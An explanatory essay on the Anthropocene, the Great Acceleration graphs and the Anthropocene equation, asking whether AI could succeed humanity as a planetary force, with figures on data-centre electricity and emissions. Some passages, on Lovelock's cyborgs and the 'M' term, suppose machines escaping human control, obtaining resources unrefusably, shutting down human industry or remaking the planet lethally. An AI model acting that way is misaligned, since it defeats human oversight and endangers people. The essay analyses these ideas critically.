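# The Anthropocene and the Great Acceleration as Frames for Artificial Intelligence

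## What the Anthropocene and the Great Acceleration measure

The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch in which human activity is a main driver of the Earth system. The Earth system is the atmosphere, oceans, ice, land and living things, studied as one interacting whole. The Anthropocene would follow the Holocene, which began about 11,700 years ago and whose fairly stable climate is the baseline for measuring human change. The Great Acceleration is the roughly simultaneous surge after 1950 in measures of human activity and of Earth-system change. Geologists rejected the Anthropocene as a formal unit in 2024, but the word is still widely used, and some writers now apply it to artificial intelligence. They suggest that AI could become a force comparable in scale to humanity's effect on the planet. Judging that claim requires knowing how large the human effect is and how Earth scientists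 measured it.

### The proposal of 2000

The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer made their case in *The Anthropocene* (2000), a two-page article in a research newsletter. They mostly listed flows in which people had overtaken nature. Industry fixed more nitrogen for fertiliser (that is, turned inert nitrogen from the air into a form plants can use) than all land ecosystems fixed naturally. Burning coal and oil released about 160 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, at least twice the output of all natural sources. People had also transformed 30 to 50% of the land surface. For nitrogen and sulphur, the measure simply compares the human flow with the natural flow of the same substance, which requires no theory of how the planet works as a whole.

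They dated the start of the Anthropocene to the late 18th century and admitted that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. They pointed to ice cores, which show carbon dioxide and methane beginning to rise at about that time, and to James Watt's steam engine, which they dated to 1784.

In the 1920s the Russian geologist Vladimir Vernadsky and two French thinkers, Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and Édouard Le Roy, coined the word "noösphere", a sphere of thought, for the growing influence of human brainpower on its own surroundings. At the end of the piece, Crutzen and Stoermer equated the noösphere with the information society and hoped that researchers and engineers would guide people towards sustainable management of the planet. They thought a working noösphere could even prevent an asteroid impact or a new ice age. Later writers, some with AI in mind, have taken the idea much further.

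### Twenty-four graphs

Crutzen was a vice-chair of the International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme, and his proposal prompted a team there, led by the Earth-system scientist Will Steffen, to look for a more systematic picture. In 2004 the team published 24 graphs covering 1750 to 2000. *The trajectory of the Anthropocene* (Steffen, Broadgate and colleagues, 2015) extended them to 2010.

Twelve of the series are socio-economic: population, GDP, foreign investment, city dwellers, energy use, fertiliser, large dams, water use, paper production, motor vehicles, telephones and international tourism. The other twelve follow the Earth system: three greenhouse gases, Antarctic ozone, surface temperature, ocean acidity, marine fish catch, shrimp farming, nitrogen reaching the coast, tropical forest loss, farmed land and the decline of wild species on land. The team started at 1750 to capture the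 industrial revolution and expected to see a human imprint growing from then on. They were surprised by how sharply the size and pace of that imprint changed from about 1950. Historians such as John McNeill already knew about this change, but Earth scientists generally did not. The name "Great Acceleration" came from a 2005 workshop in Berlin.

Choosing which 24 indicators to plot is a matter of judgement. The 2004 set included the number of McDonald's restaurants as a stand-in for globalisation. In 2015 the team replaced it with primary energy use, which affects the planet far more directly. They also dropped great floods and added ocean acidification. None of the 24 series measures computing. The closest is telephone subscriptions, which began rising sharply around 1990, forty years after most of the others.

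The Earth-system half is also less independent of the human half than it looks. Fish catch and shrimp farming are themselves human activities. The wild-species series comes from a model that takes land use as an input, so it almost inevitably follows human expansion. Steffen and colleagues call the species series an indicator of human pressure and note that correlation in time doesn't prove cause. The gas records from ice cores and the thermometer record are stronger evidence because nobody derived them from the human curves.

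The 2015 paper sets two tests for a new epoch. The state or functioning of the Earth system must have moved beyond its Holocene range, and human activity rather than natural variability must have caused the change. Atmospheric levels of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide are all well above their Holocene maximums. Temperature had only narrowly exceeded its Holocene range by 2015. The world had warmed by nearly 0.9 °C since 1901, while a warm period between 8,000 and 6,000 years ago had reached about 0.7 °C above the pre-industrial level.

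The tests also rule out two earlier start dates, leaving the mid-20th century. Some researchers argue that early farmers released enough greenhouse gas to warm the planet thousands of years ago, but Steffen and colleagues judge that the carbon dioxide rise of that time was natural, so this date fails the test of cause. Dating the start to the steam engine fails the test of size, because evidence of large shifts in the Earth system before 1950 is weak.

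A planetary force is a cause large enough to push the Earth system outside its Holocene range. For AI, the difficult test would be causation, because its effects would have to be distinguishable from those of the economy that builds and powers it.

Planetary boundaries are limits based on the same baseline. Each of the nine covers one process that regulates the Earth system, and within them conditions stay close to those of the Holocene. The Planetary Health Check (2026), a yearly assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, reports that seven have been crossed. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) places climate change, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and novel entities (such as synthetic chemicals and plastics) in the high-risk zone, and land use, freshwater and ocean acidification in the zone of increasing risk.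 Only ozone depletion and aerosols remain within their limits.

### The Anthropocene equation

Steffen and the science communicator Owen Gaffney wanted something tighter than the usual talk of humans rivalling the forces of nature. Gaffney and Steffen, in *The Anthropocene equation* (2017), took up a formula that the Earth-system scientist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber had published in 1999. For most of the planet's history, they wrote,

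dE/dt = f(A, G, I)

Here E is the Earth system and dE/dt its rate of change. A stands for astronomical forces, such as shifts in the planet's orbit or an asteroid strike. G stands for geophysical ones, such as volcanoes and colliding continents, and I for the system's internal dynamics, such as the evolution of the bacteria that first filled the air with oxygen. Over the past six decades, they argue, these three have become negligible beside H, the activity of industrialised societies:

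dE/dt = f(H), with A, G and I → 0

What counts here is the rate of change in the state of the planet, not raw power. In an article for The Conversation, the pair pointed out that the tides generate more energy than all of humanity but add nothing to the rate of change because they are steady. Warm El Niño years and cool La Niña years likewise cancel out. A machine could use a great deal of energy and still not be a planetary force if the state of the planet didn't change.

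Their worked example is temperature. Over the past 7,000 years, natural forces, mainly slow changes in the Earth's orbit, changed the global average by about 0.01 °C per century. Over the 45 years before the paper, greenhouse gases changed it by 1.7 °C per century, which is 170 times as fast. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Formally describing the Anthropocene* adds that the recent change runs in the opposite direction, since the natural trend was towards cooling.

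Comparing a 45-year rate with a 7,000-year average is not a fair measure of how much stronger people are than nature. A long average smooths out the ups and downs within it, so almost any short period of change, natural or not, will look fast beside it. Head, Steffen and colleagues, in *The Great Acceleration is real and provides a quantitative basis* (2022), put the average warming at the end of the last ice age at 0.05 °C per century over some 7,000 years, but they also describe a retreat of the polar ocean front in the North Atlantic that took three years or less. That retreat was regional, but no long average would reveal it. A like-for-like comparison would use the fastest 45 years of natural change in the Holocene, and the multiple would surely be smaller than 170.

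The finding still holds as a comparison of total changes, which doesn't depend on the length of the window in the way the ratio does. Natural cooling of 0.01 °C per century adds up to about 0.7 °C over 7,000 years, while warming of 1.7 °C per century adds up to nearly 0.8 °C in 45 years. Industrial societies therefore reversed roughly the whole net change of seven millennia in those 45 years.

In *Mathematics and the Anthropocene equation*, Heijungs, Boersema and Huppes (2017) agreed that human influence has become more important than ever but called the equation's mathematics "sloppy, wrong and empty". The Earth system is not a quantity, so it has no rate of change until someone picks a variable such as sea level. A being small compared with H does not mean that A tends to zero, and even a term near zero can affect the result. The most damaging problem is that the figure of 170 came from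 a published warming rate of 0.17 °C per decade, and nobody had to solve the equation to get it. In *Response to Heijung et al* (2017), Gaffney and Steffen stressed that their critics accepted the conclusion, and that discussing traces in sediment risks downplaying the human effect on rates of change. Both points are true, but neither justifies the notation, and the equation is best read as a verbal statement written in symbols.

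### Who counts as humanity

The 2004 graphs treated humanity as a single whole, and social scientists objected that this hid who had done what. In 2015 Steffen and colleagues responded by splitting ten of the socio-economic series into the wealthy OECD countries, the large emerging economies and the rest of the world. In 2010 the OECD countries had 18% of the world's population and 74% of its GDP. If pressure on the planet follows consumption, most of that pressure came from these countries.

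That "if" matters because GDP is only a proxy and the pattern is shifting. China became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide around 2006, and by 2013 it emitted more per person than Europe, 7.2 tonnes against 6.8. But the effects accumulate, so older emissions still count. Gaffney and Steffen accept the objection and define H as industrialised societies for this reason. Strain interviewed both of them in *The mathematics of the Anthropocene* (2017). Gaffney attributed the change to about one billion better-off people, and Steffen divided H into population, consumption and the technosphere, meaning everything humans have built, "from buildings to computers". Other writers also include the people and institutions that run the technology. Under Steffen's scheme, AI is already part of H.

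### Fast growth or acceleration

Ron Nielsen, a retired nuclear physicist, attacked the graphs from a different side. Nielsen (2018), in *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures*, fitted curves to 23 series, most of them from the Great Acceleration data, and found no abrupt acceleration around 1950 or at any other time. His main tool is the growth rate, the yearly increase divided by the size of the thing that grows:

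R = (1/S) × dS/dt

Nielsen argues that world population and GDP long followed a hyperbola, S = 1/(a − kt), where S is the size of the population or GDP and its relative growth rate, R, rises in proportion to S. Such a curve looks flat for centuries and then seems to shoot up, but it has no actual take-off point. After about 1950 the growth rates of most series fell. Nielsen calls this the Great Deceleration and thinks it may be the start of a move towards sustainability.

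Head and colleagues replied that "acceleration" was always a metaphor. They conceded that "rapid increase" would describe the curves better, but insisted that magnitude is what matters for the planet. Their figures show how both sides can be right. The last two columns of the table follow from the first three.

| | 1900 | 1950 | 2015 | Average yearly growth, 1900–1950 | Average yearly growth, 1950–2015 |
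|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 1,643 | 2,499 | 7,349 | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Energy use (exajoules a year) | 41 | 100 | 514 | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Cement (million tonnes a year) | 5 | 130 | 4,180 | 6.7% | 5.5% |

Cement clearly fits Nielsen's definition of deceleration, since its growth rate fell. Yet yearly output rose by 125 million tonnes in the first period and by 4,050 million in the second. In the ordinary physical sense, a quantity accelerates when its yearly increase gets larger, which happens as long as the square of its growth rate, R², is larger than the speed at which R falls. At 5% growth, the rate would have to drop by more than a quarter of a percentage point every year for the yearly increase to shrink. Much of the dispute is about whether "acceleration" should mean a rising growth rate or a rising yearly increase.

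Nielsen is partly right. The 2004 book described sharp changes of slope in the 1950s in every graph, but the 2015 paper already acknowledged that not all the Earth-system curves show one. Nielsen (2023), in *Towards a better understanding of the Anthropocene*, also notes that sulphur dioxide, which Crutzen and Stoermer cited as evidence, peaked around 1980. But his analysis doesn't affect the two tests, because they concern how far the Earth system has moved and who moved it, and slower percentage growth in cement doesn't bring carbon dioxide back into its Holocene range. Likewise, when something doubles every year from a small base, as some measures of AI do, its growth rate doesn't show that it has moved the Earth system far.

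### The vote of 2024

Geologists considered the narrower question of whether the rock record justifies a new unit on the official time scale. A working group proposed placing the boundary in the top 10 to 15 centimetres of mud in Crawford Lake, Canada. According to IBB-CSIC (2024), the Botanical Institute of Barcelona, the responsible subcommission voted 12 to 4 against the proposal, with 2 abstentions; approval required 60%. The working group objected to the procedure and, according to the University of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision*, to a lack of scientific counter-arguments. The International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS, 2024) upheld the result on 20 March 2024 in a statement that also called the term "an invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system". The decision therefore denied the Anthropocene formal status as a geological unit without disputing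 the evidence of human impact.

Rockström, Martin and colleagues, in *We Are in the Anthropocene* (2026), go further and treat both the precise definition and the start date as secondary, as long as the word still means a departure from Holocene conditions. The departure in temperature is no longer narrow. The decade from 2015 to 2024 averaged 1.24 °C above the pre-industrial level, and 2024 alone reached 1.52 °C. They care more about where the departure leads, so they ran a climate model to the year 3000. They found that even leftover emissions at 5% of today's level, of the kind that farming may never eliminate, could keep the planet hot.

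In the worst case that Rockström and colleagues describe, forests and soils would begin to release carbon instead of storing it, and the climate would become more sensitive as it warmed. These feedbacks could become stronger than the human pressure that started them. Feedbacks without a mind would then have replaced people as the dominant influence on the Anthropocene, so this case is relevant to any claim that one planetary force is giving way to another. The researchers do not think the planet has reached that point.

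## The argument that AI will succeed humanity as a planetary force

Several writers expect humanity to have a successor that, unlike climate feedbacks, can think. They share a short argument, though none of them lays it out in quite this way:

1. Human intelligence and organisation gave one species its effect on the planet.
2. Machines may come to exceed that intelligence.
3. So machines may become the main influence on the planet's future.

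The first step is true, but intelligence mattered less than it suggests. Paul Edwards (2025), in *Space, Time, Mass*, notes that genetically modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years but reached the scale of geological forces only in the last century or so, roughly 0.03% of that time. Earlier people hunted large mammals to extinction and managed whole landscapes with fire, but nothing they did compares with the change since 1950. They lacked fossil fuels, factories and the large organisations that run them. A machine much cleverer than any person could likewise have no more effect on the nitrogen cycle than a clever hunter-gatherer had.

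The second step has become easier to accept. In *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene* (Aeon, 2016), the philosopher Huw Price pointed out that a human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, while a machine has neither limit. He reported that most AI specialists thought human-level machine intelligence was more likely than not this century. Ten years later, in *The new Geological Age that never was*, the physicist Orfeu Bertolami (2026) lists algorithms that can outdo people at complex problems as something humanity has already made.

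The third step doesn't follow from the other two without a further premise, that superior ability leads to control of energy, materials and industry. This isn't generally true even among people, since the most intelligent people don't usually run the oil companies. Mines, power stations and chip factories have owners, and governments regulate them. Machines could still end up in charge if firms and officials delegated enough decisions to them, or if they took control against people's wishes.

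### Machinocene, Transientocene, Novacene

Price makes the most cautious prediction. He expects our grandchildren, or their grandchildren, to live in an era "perhaps more Machinocene than Anthropocene". He doesn't explain how machines would come to dominate it, but his practical advice doesn't depend on the explanation. He borrows a picture from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, in which humanity sets out into space in a fleet of giant ships. The ships must be safe and controllable, and everyone aboard needs food and shelter, but somebody also has to work out where to go. Price thought that most work on AI in 2016 dealt with safety and near-term effects such as lost jobs, and that people still knew little about which long-term futures were better or how to reach them. The fleet picture is in some tension with the name "Machinocene", because the era still belongs to people in the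 most important sense as long as they can steer.

Bertolami doubts any single name will last. He sees the Anthropocene as a transition from the Holocene to a much hotter state, with technology changing too fast for one layer of mud to represent the whole period. One layer would contain computer debris, another worn-out renewable-energy equipment, and rare metals would become more common in later layers. He proposes the name "Transientocene" because rapid change is the period's only constant feature, and suggests that this impermanence may be what troubled the geologists who voted in 2024.

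Bertolami is more specific about AI than Price. He expects firms to replace human workers with AI-run robots, because firms pursue maximum profit and machines are more productive and more compliant. The robots would also draw energy away from other uses. He therefore wants taxes on replacing workers, limits on how many can be replaced, and a quota on the share of the world's energy that the machines may use. This explains how the third step could happen, since owners would hand over industry one job at a time. But the owners would still be people, and Bertolami himself suspects that talk of AI's productivity serves to keep the present holders of economic and political power in place. A quota also works only if somebody can enforce it. He mostly describes a shift of power among people, with the loss of human control as a further danger.

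James Lovelock, who proposed the Gaia hypothesis that the Earth and its life form a single self-regulating system, went much further. He published *Novacene* in 2019, at the age of 100, with the journalist Bryan Appleyard. The book's "cyborgs" are fully electronic beings that will have designed and built themselves from existing AI systems. According to its publisher, Penguin Random House, they will think 10,000 times faster than people and regard us as we now regard plants.

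Lovelock uses evolution to argue that the cyborgs' abilities will lead to control. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* explains that he considers them the next step in natural selection because they can reproduce and evolve. But a machine needs mines, chip factories and a power supply to reproduce, so the cyborgs would already need the control of industry that the argument is supposed to establish. Fast thinking also doesn't make a copper mine produce faster. Tom Chivers, who reviewed the book for UnHerd, complained that it has no references or footnotes, which makes such large claims impossible to check.

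### Would the cyborgs keep the peace?

Lovelock was nonetheless calm about the prospect because he thought the cyborgs would need organic life, including people, to keep the planet cool. The sun is slowly getting hotter, and silicon life could not keep the Earth cool alone. Organic life does much of the cooling, which Lovelock illustrates in an NZ Herald article with a slate roof beside a conifer on a hot day. The tree cools itself by evaporating water. In a passage in The MIT Press Reader's *Gaia’s Fever*, he describes the Earth as an elderly planet orbiting a middle-aged star. An asteroid or a volcano that it once would have survived could now kill so much life that the remainder could not restore the balance, and the planet would become too hot for life. He expected no war between humans and machines because "Gaia will keep the peace," as he puts it in the extract in Nautilus, *Gaia Will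 Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*.

Lovelock's argument that machines will need people holds only if machines need a cool planet, organic life is the only adequate way of cooling it, and people are a necessary part of that life. The third condition is the weakest, because forests and plankton lived without people for a very long time, and people are the part of organic life that is now heating the planet. A machine that needed a cool Earth might sensibly begin by shutting down human industry. In Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, Lovelock says the human contribution is "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level", but this weakens his argument further, because he expects the cyborgs to be far more intelligent than people.

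He also gave up the claim that only organic life can cool the planet. The Economist reports that his cyborgs would probably also use other kinds of geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale changes to the climate. An NBC News article, excerpted in Slashdot's *100-Year-Old James Lovelock Predicts Humans Will Be Replaced By Self-Aware AI*, mentions mirrors spread over large areas of the Earth's surface. It adds that the cyborgs, which would not need oxygen or water, might later remake the planet in a way that suited them and killed us. Lovelock's own wording is compatible with this. Chivers quotes his view that "organic Gaia will probably die" eventually, and in the passage that Herbert Girardet quotes in The Ecologist's *Gaia, cyborgs and the memory industry* (2025), the new beings need us "initially at least". That period might be short, since they would get through 10,000 years of thought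 in one year.

Chivers, writing in UnHerd, disputes Lovelock's claim that the machines would need a cool planet. He argues that machines as powerful as those Lovelock imagines might have no reason to keep the Earth recognisable, and could strip away the warm atmosphere or turn the whole planet into memory banks and processors. Girardet, by contrast, sees AI as a set of systems that imitate patterns in human language, and finds it implausible that they would develop a sense of responsibility, even in their own interest. Chivers's objection is stronger, because a system could protect the things its task depends on without a sense of responsibility or any inner life. Lovelock gives no good reason to think those things would always include a cool planet with life on it.

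Lovelock made one exception to his optimism, for the idea of letting adaptive computer systems evolve on military platforms, which he called "potentially the deadliest idea yet introduced" for the replacement of organic life. But if mutual need guaranteed peace, it wouldn't matter much where the machines first evolved. By giving this warning, Lovelock concedes Chivers's main point that the outcome depends on how people build the machines and what they tell them to do.

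Girardet also objects that Lovelock overlooked how much electricity all this would take. That is a fair complaint about AI's effect on the environment, whether or not machines ever take control.

### A technosphere already out of control

The geologist Peter Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, thinks people lost control some time ago, and AI has no special part in his account. His technosphere contains most of the world's people, along with their farm animals, phones, armies, corporations and legal treatises. Nobody designed it as a whole; it grew piecemeal through feedbacks that most people knew nothing about, and he calls it "effectively autonomous, i.e., largely beyond human control".

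Three rules describe how the technosphere works. The rule of agency is that every system has the purpose of ensuring its own survival, which does not imply consciousness. The rule of performance is that the parts of a system act to support that purpose, and the rule of provision is that the system enables, compels or rewards them so that they do. For example, people work for wages to live, and their work keeps the power stations running. In *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk*, Mendes (2021) explains an earlier rule, that people cannot control a technological system with a wider range of behaviour than their own. Haff wrote that "the technosphere is not a giant version of a navy ship," which more or less contradicts Tallinn's image of a fleet.

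In a 2017 reply, *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, Donges, Lucht, Will Steffen and a colleague call this an extreme position. They accept that societies get locked into technologies, for example because investors in fossil fuels want to recover their money. But governments banned CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and Germany decided to give up nuclear power. Donges and colleagues credit such decisions to "macro-agency", the collective ability of institutions to redirect technology on a scale that no individual can reach. They also object that Haff's scheme gives no role to people's ability to think about their situation and change what they do. Haff answered in 2023 that physical necessity sets the limits within which humanitarian principles can operate.

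Restating Haff's side, Edwards writes that attempts to control the technosphere often fail because some people resist and the system finds other ways to meet its "needs". Yet in the same essay he describes a NASA animation that compares the ozone layer with and without the CFC ban. Without it, ozone keeps thinning over the entire planet. The ban is a very clear case of people steering the technosphere, but a fairly easy one, because it involved only one family of chemicals. World energy use, which matters most to Haff, kept growing throughout the Great Acceleration. So "largely beyond human control" is a defensible description of energy use, but "autonomous" is too strong. Haff's idea of agency doesn't justify the word, because it is broad enough to include hurricanes.

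Haff's account makes AI look like one more component of an old system, but it also gives a reason to think AI could be more than that, though he doesn't mention AI. He argues that improving human lives and preparing for disasters take ever more energy, and that growing energy use brings harmful side effects, such as cyber weapons and climate change, at an ever faster rate. Eventually people's biological limits would keep them from adapting quickly enough to do their part in the technosphere, and it would fall apart. Machines that adapted faster would remove that limit, but they would also remove the main reason the technosphere supports people, which is that it needs them to run. Mendes notes that the technosphere is not yet autonomous enough to do without human labour. AI could change that, and people would then be in a new and considerably worse condition than the old one Haff describes.

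### A planetary mind

Boris Shoshitaishvili (2020), in *From Anthropocene to Noosphere*, reads the same post-1950 curves in two ways. They can show a rupture between humanity, as a material force, and the rest of the Earth system (the Anthropocene), or a species becoming aware of itself and its planet as it grows more connected (the noösphere, or sphere of thought). In a passage that P2P Foundation's *Great Acceleration* reproduces, he describes the noösphere literature as hopeful, occasionally utopian, and central to Eastern European work, and says that scholars in Western Europe and the Americas prefer the Anthropocene. He thinks a balanced view needs both. The two ideas overlap more than this contrast suggests, since Rispoli (2022) describes the noösphere as an awareness that joins cultural and geological agency.

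In *Planetary Sapience*, Benjamin Bratton describes the planetary mind's hardware as a "smart exoskeleton" that the Earth has only just evolved, made up of satellites, cables, data centres and the people who work with them. His best example is climate change, which scientists know about because a worldwide network of instruments and computers measures and models the global average temperature, something nobody can observe directly. He complains that companies now use this network mainly to predict what individual people will do next. He wants to use it instead for the "terraforming" of the Earth, by which he means deliberately redesigning planetary systems that people have so far changed by accident.

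Bratton is surely right that computing made this knowledge possible, but knowing about a problem does not give anyone control over it. Edwards cites an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assessment of the main climate models since 1970, which found that most of them projected temperature quite well once it corrected for actual emissions. People have therefore had decent forecasts for about half a century, yet emissions have kept rising. A planetary mind with no authority over power stations could observe the climate very well but could not cut emissions itself. Bratton seems aware of this, since he presents terraforming as a political project that people still have to take up.

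### When AI would need its own letter

The Anthropocene equation offers a way to make the disagreement more exact. As it stands, AI belongs inside H, the human term, as part of the technosphere, which Gaffney and Steffen split further into energy, knowledge and political economy. AI adds mostly to knowledge, data centres draw on energy, and political economy covers the markets, laws and governments that decide what to build and who pays for it. An AI that succeeded humanity would need a term of its own, say M for machines:

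dE/dt = f(H, M)

There are two possible grounds for giving AI its own letter in Gaffney and Steffen's equation: size and independence. Human activity is strictly part of the Earth system's internal dynamics (I), but Gaffney and Steffen gave it a separate letter, H, because its scale and speed had become unique. By that precedent, AI could qualify by having a large enough effect. Cement could too, so qualifying by size would not show that AI will succeed humanity. On the second ground, AI would become separate from H if its use of energy and materials no longer depended on people's decisions, so that it would continue even if governments and companies tried to stop it.

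Whether AI succeeds humanity depends only on whether it becomes independent of people, which has little to do with its intelligence. A system that answers questions in a building somebody else powers is still part of H, however brilliant it is. Even a mediocre system would fall outside H if it could obtain electricity, chips and repairs without anyone being able to refuse. Even if Bertolami's robots replaced every miner and engineer, people would remain in control as long as the robots' owners or a government could switch them off. To be a planetary force, an independent machine would also have to use resources on a large scale.

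The difficult cases are in between. For example, officials might still sign every permit for a new data centre, while no country dares to refuse one for fear of falling behind. Formally, humans would still be making the decision. Haff would call that control an illusion, and Donges and colleagues would ask whether the countries could agree to stop together, as they did with CFCs. The second test is better because it covers what institutions could do as well as what they are doing. As long as the countries could stop, AI's effects belong in H, even if the permits are unwise. If they could not, M would have arrived, whether or not any machine had intended it.

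### Does the idea distract from the climate?

Some critics object to the whole debate about AI succeeding humanity. In *The Transhumanist Anthropocene*, Schütze and Latzer (2026) argue that transhumanism, the belief that technology can and should take people beyond their biological limits, has become the leading edge of digital technology. Humans once used their power mainly to transform the Earth, but they now also use it to transform human bodies and minds, and Schütze and Latzer see visions of superintelligence as part of this change. They argue that this makes the climate crisis seem less urgent, because there is less reason to cut emissions now if enhanced humans or superhuman machines will solve the crisis, or if people can leave the planet.

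Schütze and Latzer's evidence is mostly indirect. They cite an account of mining companies in the Atacama desert that use AI to extract more from finite deposits, which makes it harder to imagine the deposits running out. They also point to the IPCC's reliance on technology for removing carbon dioxide, and to a 2019 poll in which 52% of 723 climate negotiators and scientists approved of solar geoengineering as an emergency measure. None of this measures whether people who believe in superintelligence care less about the climate. The poll could easily suggest the reverse, since people who approve of emergency measures presumably think there may be an emergency. When Paul Crutzen put forward the idea of cooling the planet this way in 2006, he meant it as a last resort in case emissions did not fall enough. Schütze and Latzer add that the trajectory they describe is only one of several and not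 yet fully realised.

A defender of the argument can reply that predicting AI will succeed humanity doesn't mean welcoming it. If machines might one day control energy and industry, anyone who cares about the climate has a reason to care who controls the machines. Bertolami worries about both the climate and control of the machines, and wants AI regulated partly because of the climate.

The reply works less well for Lovelock. He took the danger of heat very seriously, but he also wrote that by giving rise to the cyborgs "we have, just in time, redeemed ourselves" for harming the Earth, and that only they can guide Gaia through what is coming. Anyone who believed that would have some excuse for relaxing about emissions, which Price's readers don't have, because he doesn't claim to know where the fleet is going.

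## How much AI changes the Earth system now

At present AI is part of the human economy, and it affects the planet both directly and indirectly. The data centres that train and run AI models use electricity, water and metals, cause emissions and give off heat. These direct effects are small so far and fairly easy to measure. The indirect effects come from what AI leads the rest of the economy to do, such as pumping more oil or running a power grid with less waste. They are probably larger, but it's unclear whether they will help or harm the planet overall.

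### Electricity and emissions

The best world figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA). In April 2026, its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* put the electricity use of all data centres at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17% more than the year before. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Data centres accounted for a larger share of the year's growth, roughly one-twelfth. They added about 70 TWh, while world use rose by some 830 TWh, or 3%.

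Much of this electricity goes to services such as email, films and banking rather than AI. The IEA expects all data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, 465 TWh more than in 2025, and AI-focused ones to triple their use. Tripling adds twice the starting amount, so unless the other data centres use less in 2030, the AI-focused ones can't have used much more than 230 TWh in 2025, or 0.8% of the world's electricity.

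The IEA's newer *World Energy Outlook*, from November 2026, puts the 2030 total slightly higher, at about 1,000 TWh. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes the figure to the scenario that includes policies governments have firmly developed, even if not yet in force. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports the corresponding rise in emissions and shows that emissions depend heavily on location. By 2030, natural gas should supply around 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States, and renewables should supply around 70% in the European Union. In China, coal should supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres.

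In its April report, the IEA expected data-centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2035, which implies roughly 175 million tonnes now. That is about half of one per cent of the roughly 38 billion tonnes the world emits each year from fossil fuels. A 70% rise would add about 120 million tonnes. This is small beside the total, but Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article on the outlook published by the climate website Carbon Brief, reports that world emissions may have peaked in 2025. Near a peak, even small additions can decide whether the total falls.

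Investors seem to take a similar view of AI's size. The IEA found no general lift in energy companies' share prices since the launch of ChatGPT, because AI's demand is too small relative to the whole energy sector. Makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment did benefit, because data centres strain particular places and supply chains. By 2027, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Some American developers are building their own gas plants rather than wait for a grid connection. To be reliable, these plants need 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses.

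Water and materials are harder to add up, because the harm depends so much on where they come from. A data centre does more damage by drawing water from a dry river basin than by drawing the same amount from a wet one. In their 2025 commentary *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, Gaffney, Luers and colleagues therefore ask data centres to avoid heavy water use in water-stressed regions and to design for the reuse of materials.

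### How a steep curve flattens

AI's growth looks much faster when measured by computing capacity than by energy use. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. World energy use took about 27 years to double during the Great Acceleration. The doubling times in the table are calculated from the growth rates.

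| | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity, since 2022 | 230% | 7 months |
| Electricity use of AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Electricity use of all data centres, 2025 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| World electricity use, 2025 | 3% | 23 years |
| World energy use, 1950–2015 | 2.6% | 27 years |

The growth rates fall sharply from the top of the table to the bottom. Better chips explain part of the first drop. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's H100 chip counts for about three times as much computing as the older A100 but has a power rating only 1.75 times as high. Further down the table, the growth rates combine AI with much larger sources of demand that grow slowly. Electricity is only part of energy use, and the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026) found that total energy demand grew much more slowly than electricity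 use in 2025.

Whether AI is a planetary force, though, depends on how much it changes the planet itself, which the table doesn't include. If every data centre shut down tomorrow and nothing replaced it, carbon dioxide emissions would fall by about half of one per cent, and the atmosphere would keep moving away from Holocene conditions at almost the same speed. AI's direct effects therefore don't make it a planetary force now. If its electricity use kept growing at 50% a year for a decade, that use would be about 58 times as large, and AI could then be a planetary force.

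### A tenth planetary boundary?

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, think AI is already dangerous enough to be added to the nine planetary boundaries as a tenth, because of the heat it produces. Computers turn practically all their electricity into heat, and AI agents could increase the amount of computing without anyone asking for it, by doing people's thinking for them and assigning work to other agents.

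They also doubt that better hardware will solve the problem. Physics sets a minimum energy for processing one bit, about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and modern chips typically use 100,000 times as much because useful computing has to be fast. This seems to me the weaker half of their case, since engineers could halve the energy per bit about 16 times before reaching that minimum, even if they never get that far.

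Their deadline comes from the Earth energy imbalance, the rate at which the planet gains heat because it absorbs more energy from the sun than it radiates to space. They treat the planet as a tank with limited room left. The world is about 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming, and they take it that 4.76 × 10²³ joules warm the climate by one degree. The remaining room is therefore

0.3 °C × 4.76 × 10²³ J/°C ≈ 1.42 × 10²³ J

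The imbalance is 1.36 watts per square metre, which over the Earth's whole surface comes to 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. Dividing one by the other gives the time left:

1.42 × 10²³ J ÷ 2.19 × 10²² J per year ≈ 6.5 years

Zhu and Zhu think that unchecked growth in AI could shorten this to four or five years.

The division is correct, but AI's heat accounts for almost none of the imbalance. All data centres together used 485 TWh in 2025, which is about 1.75 × 10¹⁸ joules, or 0.008% of the yearly imbalance. Even 1,000 TWh in 2030 would be under 0.02%. Zhu and Zhu concede that carbon emissions are the main driver of the imbalance and that AI's heat is "currently a minor factor".

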